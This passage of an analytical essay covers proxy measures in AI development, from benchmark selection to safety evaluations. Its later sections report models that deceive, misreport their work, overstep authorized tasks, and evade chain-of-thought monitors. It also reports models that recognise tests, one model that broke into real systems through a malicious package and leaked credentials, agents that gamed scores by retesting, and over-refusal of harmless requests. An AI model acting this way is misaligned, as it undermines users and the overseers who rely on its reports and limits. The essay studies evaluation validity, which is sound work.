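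That result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had 80 measures to choose from and appear to have picked the best one using the same 25 corpora. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks, shows how large this effect can be. The best single measure had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the true scores when they chose it using all the results, but 0.54 when they chose it on some benchmarks and tested it on others. For a combination of three measures, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.78. A combination of all 80 had a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting, compared with 0.36 for *loss* on ordinary web text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

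### When the small runs mislead

In *DataDecide*, all models of a given size used the same training settings. In practice, a company tunes its large model's settings to the corpus it has chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore argue that the target should be each corpus's performance with the settings that work best for it.

The *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step changes the model, was the setting that mattered most. The researchers compared a well-known web corpus with a version from which they had removed more repeated text. The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher one. A comparison at only one of these rates would have reflected the learning rate as well as the data.

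Their explanation starts from the effect of a single training step on the loss for a separate set of test text:

change in loss ≈ −η × alignment + (η² / 2) × curvature

Here η is the learning rate. Alignment measures how well a step that improves predictions on the training text also improves them on the test text. The curvature term measures how much a larger step overshoots. Suppose corpus A has an alignment of 10 and a curvature term of 2,000, and corpus B has 9 and 1,000. A reduces the loss more at learning rates below 0.002, and B reduces it more at higher rates. At very low learning rates, the curvature term is negligible, so the corpus with the higher alignment reduces the loss more.

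Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 corpora, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters tuned separately for each corpus. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92, for all three kinds of small model, at rates below 0.0001. The very low rate makes each small model worse but a better proxy, because the small models are used only to rank the corpora.

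These results suggest that the 80 per cent from *DataDecide* may overstate how well small runs predict the results of a tuned large model. Its small and large models used settings from the same general rules, so both could score better with the same corpora for reasons that disappear after tuning. Neither project measured the size of this effect.

Wang and colleagues trained on each text only once, but the best number of repetitions can depend on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that, on data derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters but a higher loss for one with 80 million. If the better choice can change when a model roughly doubles in size, a developer needs results from several sizes before trusting a small run to set the number of repetitions.

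### Leaderboard entries chosen from many variants

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with a formula like the one used to train reward models. A model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private variants on the site and made only the best one public. Meta tested 27 private variants in the period before it released Llama 4. A company that chooses this way gets a better model if the variants really differ in quality, but the winner's rating will be too high, like the meter readings of the chosen melons.

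The expected inflation is easiest to calculate when all the variants are equally good. The winner's lead then comes entirely from chance, and its expected size is the standard error of one rating times 2.00, the expected maximum of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, and ignoring ties, that standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

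| Votes per variant | Standard error | Inflation for the best of 5 | Inflation for the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 13 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 4 points | 7 points |

A lead of 22 points corresponds to winning 53 per cent of comparisons. That is a small difference to a user, but it can change the order of models with similar ratings.

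If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true ratings and the voting error each have a standard deviation of 11 points. The winner's measured rating will then be about 31 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real and half inflation. The inflation is smaller than with identical variants because quality also affects which one wins.

LMArena, which operates the site, replied that it publishes ratings only for models that companies release, so a company can't simply report its highest test result. It also said that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to test more variants.

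The first point answers the objection only if the published rating is based mainly on votes cast after the choice. With 1,000 votes before the choice and 9,000 after, pooling them would reduce an inflation of 22 points to about 2, and using only the later votes would remove it. The second point is about access, but a company that tests 27 variants still has an advantage over one that can afford to build only two.

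New votes also can't correct for voters' tastes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users somewhat favoured agreeable answers, so a variant that won partly by being agreeable would have the same advantage in a new round of voting.

To estimate how much any other benchmark winner's score is inflated, a reader needs the standard error and the number of candidates tried. Published comparisons often omit the standard error. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. They also cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. When a benchmark is saturated, the best models' scores are hard to tell apart, so chance has more influence over which model comes first.

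### Passing tests and usable code

Programming benchmarks usually run a model's code against automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, contains 500 problems reported to open-source projects. The model proposes a change to the project's code, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the code then passes tests based on the original human solution. A project's maintainers also care whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

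In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared how often an AI agent's code passed tests with how often it was ready to use. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of them, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use without further work. Typical faults were missing documentation, missing tests and poor code quality. With so few tasks and one agent, the share of usable solutions is very uncertain.

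METR followed this in 2026 with a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This estimate corrects for the maintainers' own unreliability. They accepted only 68 per cent of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR divided the acceptance rates of the AI-written changes by 0.68. The result applies only to first drafts, because the agents could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

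Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4 per cent, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate among the other 362 is unknown but probably much lower, because models usually solved them.

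OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the faulty tests worse than random noise, because they favour models that remember the solutions. A test may require a detail, such as a particular function name, that isn't in the problem description, and a model usually can't supply it without remembering the original solution. If all 82 faulty problems were like this, a perfect programmer with no memory of the solutions would score 84 per cent, and higher scores would mostly reflect memory or luck.

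Neither METR nor OpenAI measured validity directly, which would require maintainers to judge both passing and failing code from the same sample. A hypothetical example shows why both are needed. If 60 per cent of changes pass the tests and maintainers would accept half of those but none of the failing changes, the correlation between passing and acceptance is 0.53. If they would also accept one failing change in ten, it drops to 0.41. Both values are moderate, but they depend on an assumed acceptance rate for failing changes.

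This correlation applies to individual changes, but a company choosing between models needs to know the correlation between the models' test scores and their acceptance rates. If maintainers reject half of every model's passing code, test scores overstate how much usable code each model writes but still rank the models correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the rejected share differs between models. A model that passes 70 per cent of tests and has half its passing code accepted produces less usable code than one that passes 60 per cent and has two thirds accepted. Training a model only to pass tests could create such differences, because it rewards nothing else that maintainers want.

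### The top scorer among N programs

Selecting programs by a quick test can fail even without retraining. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, asked a language model to write programs that find *motifs*, short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. The quick test used artificial data for 15 proteins. A fuller benchmark used real DNA for 53 proteins and measured how well each program's motifs distinguished sequences that a protein binds from other parts of the genome. A benchmark score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

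The programs came from two pools of attempts in which the model could not learn from earlier results. The instructions for the first pool, of 114 programs, made the model follow a scientific procedure with hypotheses and predictions. The instructions for the second pool left this procedure out. Smith scored 83 of the second pool's programs on both tests. He repeatedly drew N programs at random from one pool, took the one with the highest proxy score and recorded its result on the fuller benchmark.

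The fuller result rose with N and then levelled off in the second pool, but it fell as N grew in the first. It fell because one program in the first pool had the highest proxy score, about 0.87, but did badly on real DNA. That program is always selected from a batch that contains it, and larger batches are more likely to contain it. A random batch of 15 different programs from the pool includes it 13 per cent of the time, and a batch of 57 includes it half the time. Among the other programs, the fuller result mostly rose with the proxy score.

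This is the same problem as the trick answer in best-of-n sampling. The difference between the pools is weak evidence that one set of instructions is safer than the other, because if one program in 114 fails in this way, a pool of 83 has a 48 per cent chance of containing none. As in drug screening, a second stage would guard against the problem with little extra testing, for example by running the fuller benchmark on the five programs with the highest proxy scores.

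The proxy scores also show that a table based on the normal distribution can overstate selection intensity. The best of 15 draws from a normal distribution is expected to be 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. In the first pool, the figure was only 1.11, because scores bunched near the top and had a longer tail among the poor programs.

Smith also let agents revise their programs repeatedly, which selects more strongly for a high proxy score than choosing once does. The simplest such arrangement reached an average proxy score of 0.89, compared with an expected 0.85 for the best of 15 independent attempts. The advantage disappeared on the fuller benchmark, where the best program from this arrangement scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. That independent attempt had a proxy score of only 0.80, so choosing by proxy score would probably have missed it.

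In one run, the result on the fuller evaluation rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept raising the proxy score. This is overoptimisation within a single line of programs. All the results come from one language model and one scientific problem.

### Adding a few costly measurements to many cheap ones

A selector can also use a proxy without simply picking the option that scores best on it. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the best of several options, called arms, with as few costly measurements as possible. Each costly measurement X comes with a cheap proxy score Y for the same case. The selector already knows each arm's average proxy score, because cheap scores are plentiful.

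Suppose a company wants to know how often maintainers would accept a model's code. X is a maintainer's verdict on one change, and Y is the result of the automated tests. If the changes sent for review happened to pass the tests more often than the model's changes usually do, the sample was probably lucky, and the company should lower its estimate of the acceptance rate. The adjustment is:

adjusted result = X − β × (Y − average Y)

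The term in brackets averages zero, so for any fixed β the adjustment doesn't change the expected result. It does change the noise. If X and Y both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of adjusted result = 1 + β² − 2ρβ

The variance is smallest when β equals ρ, where it is 1 − ρ². The proxy then removes a share ρ² of the noise variance, or 25 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and 49 per cent at 0.7. A badly chosen β can increase the variance. With ρ = 0.3 and β = 1, it rises from 1 to 1.4.

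If the selector has only N cheap scores instead of an unlimited number, and costly results for n of the same cases, the variance of the estimated average becomes:

variance = (1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / N

Sampling error in the part of the result that the proxy predicts shrinks with all N test results, while error in the rest shrinks only with the n reviews. With the invented correlation of 0.53, 100 reviews and 1,000 test results give about the same precision as 135 reviews alone. Unlimited test results would raise that equivalent to only 140 reviews, so further gains soon require more reviews.

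A moderate proxy helps less here than in direct selection, because the gain is proportional to the square of the correlation rather than to the correlation itself. But the proxy's mistakes don't bias the selection. If the tests favour one model's style, that model's average test score will be too high, but the adjustment subtracts that average and leaves the estimated acceptance rate correct. The correlations also differ: in direct selection, r is the correlation between proxy and target scores across candidates, whereas ρ here is the correlation between X and Y across cases for the same candidate. Tests could therefore rank models poorly and still have a useful ρ for each of them.

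For a fixed level of confidence, the number of measurements of the true target needed for each arm is roughly proportional to (1 − ρ²) / gap², where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true target, and the gap is how far the arm is behind the best one. Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of reviews needed. With acceptance rates of 45 and 50 per cent, a conventional statistical test needs about 1,560 reviews per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Using a proxy with a correlation of 0.53 reduces this to about 1,120.

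The selector usually doesn't know ρ and has to estimate it from the same resource-intensive measurements of the true target. If the selector treats this estimate as exact and it is too high, the remaining noise looks too small and the selector may stop too early. Ma and colleagues' method instead calculates a cautious upper limit for the remaining noise and updates it as results arrive. It drops arms that are clearly worse and keeps measuring the others.

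In a test that replayed records of car-loan pricing, with language models and a conventional statistical model supplying the proxy scores, the method reduced the number of costly measurements by up to 61 per cent compared with using none of the proxies. Under the formula, that reduction would correspond to a correlation of about 0.78. The mathematical guarantee assumes normally distributed results, which accept-or-reject verdicts are not.

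### Predicting many benchmarks from a few

Running every benchmark on every new model is also expensive, but many benchmarks give similar information. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) analysed the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Two underlying dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between models. Eight dimensions were enough for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards.

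A developer can therefore run a few benchmarks and predict the others from the correlations among earlier models' scores. Smola's formula uses standardised scores:

predicted scores = C × R⁻¹ × scores on the benchmarks run

R contains the correlations among the benchmarks the developer runs, and C contains the correlations between those benchmarks and the ones the developer skips. This is the indirect index that breeders use, with each skipped benchmark as a target.

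The choice of which benchmarks to run depends on what they predict. Smola gives the example of three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other tests and their average, and one test that correlates with nothing else. A method that looks for the most uncertain score would soon choose the unrelated test, but its result says nothing about the others. Smola recommends adding one benchmark at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases this total:

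total = sum, over all benchmarks, of the correlation with the best proxy chosen so far

Negative correlations count as zero. In the example, this method starts with one chemistry test, which represents all three, and then adds the average of the other two. Its total is always at least 63 per cent of the highest possible total for the same number of benchmarks.

Across 11 collections of scores, this approach was significantly better at predicting the skipped scores in about half to two thirds of comparisons with methods that select the most uncertain or informative benchmarks, and it was never significantly worse. It also worked well for models released after the selection. But in one collection, too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably.

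The method leaves out the unrelated test because its scores don't help predict scores on the other tests. For the same reason, the other tests can't predict its scores, so a developer who cares about what it measures has to run it separately. Maintainers' acceptance of code could be similarly unrelated to benchmark scores, and a developer can't tell from a table of those scores unless some of the models in it have also been through human review.

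## Selecting and training models on safety evaluations

Before releasing a language model, developers want to know whether it will deceive users, exceed its permissions or help someone cause serious harm. Such behaviour may occur very rarely or only in situations too dangerous to set up, so developers run *safety evaluations*, which place the model in constructed situations, and use its behaviour there as a proxy.

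If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 typical conversations has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such cases daily. Testers therefore design situations likely to provoke bad behaviour. This gives them more cases to study, but the results may not predict behaviour in ordinary use well.

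The validity of most safety evaluations is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would need scores for many models on the same test and a reliable record of how each model behaved after release. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Companies use different tasks, judges and limits on the number of attempts.

### Accepting a model or training it on the test

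A developer can use a safety test to reject finished models that fail it, or to reward a model during training for passing. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that developers should use such tests to accept or reject models but not to train them.

In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, and 10 per cent of them produce an *aligned* model, one that acts as its developers intend. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, which gives it a validity of 0.62. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, the accepted model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models would pass out of every 100 candidates.

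If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10 per cent. He assumes that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its parameters to pass, so training would probably hide the problem instead of fixing it. He acknowledges that this is an intuition, whereas the 50 per cent follows mathematically from his assumptions.

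He likens the two approaches to two ways of finding a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Someone who stops strangers in the street will probably find a real French speaker. Someone who first puts up a poster with the sentence and offers a prize will attract people who have looked up the translation.

The harm from training on the test depends on how often the training makes a model safer and how often it only changes the test result. Suppose 20 per cent of candidate models are unsafe, and the test flags 80 per cent of the unsafe ones and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Suppose also that the test flags only 20 per cent of the models that are still unsafe after being trained on it.

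| Use of the test | Unsafe candidates | Unsafe candidates flagged | Validity | Unsafe among accepted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to accept or reject | 20% | 80% | 0.75 | 5% |
| Also in training, which makes no model safer | 20% | 20% | 0.22 | 17% |
| Also in training, which makes half of the unsafe models safe | 10% | 20% | 0.18 | 9% |
| Also in training, which makes 70% of the unsafe models safe | 6% | 20% | 0.15 | 5% |

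With these numbers, training on the test is worthwhile only if it makes more than about 70 per cent of the unsafe models safe. The developer can't tell from the test whether it has, because about 92 per cent of candidates pass if training made no model safer and 94 per cent pass if it made 70 per cent of the unsafe ones safe.

MacDermott also considers the objection that real tests are worse and aligned models rarer than in his example. If 1 per cent of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, an accepted model has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. As in hiring, when few candidates are suitable, many of those accepted will be unsuitable. He suggests combining several independent tests. Passing five such tests would raise the chance to 24 per cent, but only if the tests' errors were unrelated, which is hard to arrange when the same people design them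 all.

### Rejecting a model and trying again

If each new candidate comes from an unrelated training idea, a developer can reject any number of models without making the test less informative. In the first row of the table, 5 per cent of accepted models are unsafe whether the first candidate passes or the tenth. Retrying is riskier when the candidates have something in common.

One reader of MacDermott's post replied that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or so hard that almost none do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every candidate is unsafe, and that otherwise 20 per cent are unsafe, as before. A model that passes at the first attempt then has an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe. If a model passes only after three others have failed, the chance is 66 per cent, because the failures are evidence that the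 whole approach is flawed.

Retesting a rejected model after small changes is also riskier than testing a new candidate. If developers give each failing model up to four more attempts, with changes that don't make it safer or alter its odds of passing, the unsafe share of accepted models rises from 5 to 14 per cent. In practice, developers also use the scores to decide what to try next, so repeated testing gradually becomes more like training. MacDermott accepts that this can fit models too closely to the test, but considers it a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

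In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

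Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less prone to "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. The two results may be related, because training a model to persist through obstacles can also make it continue when it lacks permission.

OpenAI planned to keep the model's base and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That precaution helps even if the safety evaluations have low validity.

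OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released, on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 came from the same base as GPT-6.1, its passing is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from an unrelated model would be.

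### When a model recognises the test

According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of *evaluation awareness* than GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a test less valid if the model then behaves differently than it would in real use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. If the same share of the unsafe models in the earlier example recognised the test and always behaved well when they did, the test would flag 64 per cent of unsafe models instead of 78 per cent. The unsafe share of accepted models would rise from 5.4 to 8.8 per cent.

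This calculation assumes that a model either always recognises the test or never does. If a model recognises some tests but not others, running more tests helps to catch it, unless they all have the same artificial features. The melon buyer faced the same limit when taking repeated readings through a thick rind.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engaged in *metagaming*, or reasoning about what a test or its graders are looking for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

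As with automated tests of code, the error makes the ranking less accurate only when it affects some models more than others. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.70, and models' awareness of being tested adds an unrelated effect with half the standard deviation of the original scores. The validity then falls to 0.63.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's post, describes a chart in which newer and more capable models had higher awareness on every test shown. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes from GPT-6.2's similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but the production study shows that we cannot tell from greater awareness alone whether the scores are too high or too low.

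OpenAI tries to make some tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. It removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When a task involves software tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the environment is artificial, so OpenAI has to keep checking the results against live use.

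In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, the instructions told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

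In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but still continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe, partly because it had never run a test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

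Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because the exercise was in fact simulated, Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict real-world behaviour.

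### Automated researchers that improve safety scores

Companies are also starting to use AI agents to find ways of making models safer, with safety tests as the measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the agents never saw the test questions, but they saw the scores and used them to choose what to try next. This approach falls between using a test to accept or reject finished models and training directly on it.

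The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would propose a training method, write the code, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive its scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured improvement on each benchmark as the share of the possible gain:

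share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these three shares, which is the cube root of their product. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, its score was zero. This rewarded methods that improved results on every benchmark and made it harder to succeed by exploiting the errors of one.

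The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability or that copied answers from a stronger model. They kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents. They also tested the best methods with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test, and a judge scores the result.

For all ten problems, the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, the methods reduced the unwanted behaviour for almost every problem and conversation length. The Petri results are the less biased test, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to audit.

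Optimising a single benchmark worked much less well. When the agents saw only one benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 12 per cent and closed it by 2 per cent, respectively.

The researchers repeated this with three benchmarks for *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and their best methods produced almost no average improvement on the tests they hadn't seen. Some methods raised the score simply by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80 per cent of the gap, while those they accepted closed 29 per cent.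 In the worst case, the model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

For two problems, the researchers also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
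| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audits, methods from the middle of the ranking provided almost all the improvement, and the best methods added little or nothing more. Chance may account for some of this, because the best method was the top scorer of about 150. If 150 equally good methods typically answered half the questions correctly on a 200-question benchmark, the luckiest would score about 9 percentage points above the average. The deception benchmarks also all came from one test, MASK, so they may share errors that the agents could exploit. Chen and colleagues note that four methods per problem are too few to show whether the gains level off.

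The check on general ability was also fairly weak. Scores on an instruction-following benchmark fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The researchers still accepted these methods because the benchmark had so few questions that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would have counted as significant.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent retested an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and one such retest reached the top three. None of the methods reported in the main results came from cheating.

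Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, highlighted that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the 28 human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because only they could improve their methods after seeing the scores.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on Petri's alignment measure, close to the 72 per cent scored by the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, though the researchers rejected any data that increased evaluation awareness or made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

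Chen and colleagues warn that all these tests are proxies for behaviour in real use. They did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the agents can work only on problems that someone already knows how to measure.

### Training on some measures and holding others back

The study suggests that developers can improve safety by optimising for several different evaluations at once. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 also supports training for safety. Before release, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate restriction made a task impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic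 released it.

Anthropic now considers this a mistake. The small difference showed only that the evaluations couldn't reliably distinguish the versions, not that the versions were equally safe. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and trained it further on a wider range of such exercises. It then measured *biased reasoning*, the tendency to interpret evidence selectively to justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, the copy averaged 5.2 before the extra exercises and 2.8 after them, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had kept this evaluation out of training, so the model seems to have learned more than how to pass the exercises. But the evaluation is also a simulation, and its judge is another model.

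Training on proxies can therefore work. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues this, on the grounds that current language models are fairly well aligned in some important ways. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, notes that ordinary training already includes many proxies for alignment, because very few things have exactly zero correlation with it. So developers should choose some measures to train on and hold back others for testing.

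A measure held back from training is most useful if its errors differ from those of the measures used in training. Suppose a developer trains models on test A and keeps test B for the final check. The training makes no model safer, but afterwards A flags only 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. If B still flags 80 per cent of them, and its errors are unrelated to A's, 4 per cent of the models that pass both tests are unsafe. If training on A also reduces B's detection rate to 50 per cent, 10 per cent of the models that pass both are unsafe.

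OpenAI tries to preserve one such measure by hiding the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, from the automated graders used in reinforcement learning. If graders penalised signs of misbehaviour in this reasoning, the model might learn to omit those signs while still misbehaving. Hiding the reasoning removes that direct pressure, so monitors can still check it for misbehaviour.

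A model's chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be informative. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Anthropic found a related problem when it ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, in which the model claimed that the environment was a simulation, but about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

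Developers could measure how much training on one test weakens the others. They could take a model with a known fault, train it against one detection method, and check how often the fault remains and how well the other methods still find it.
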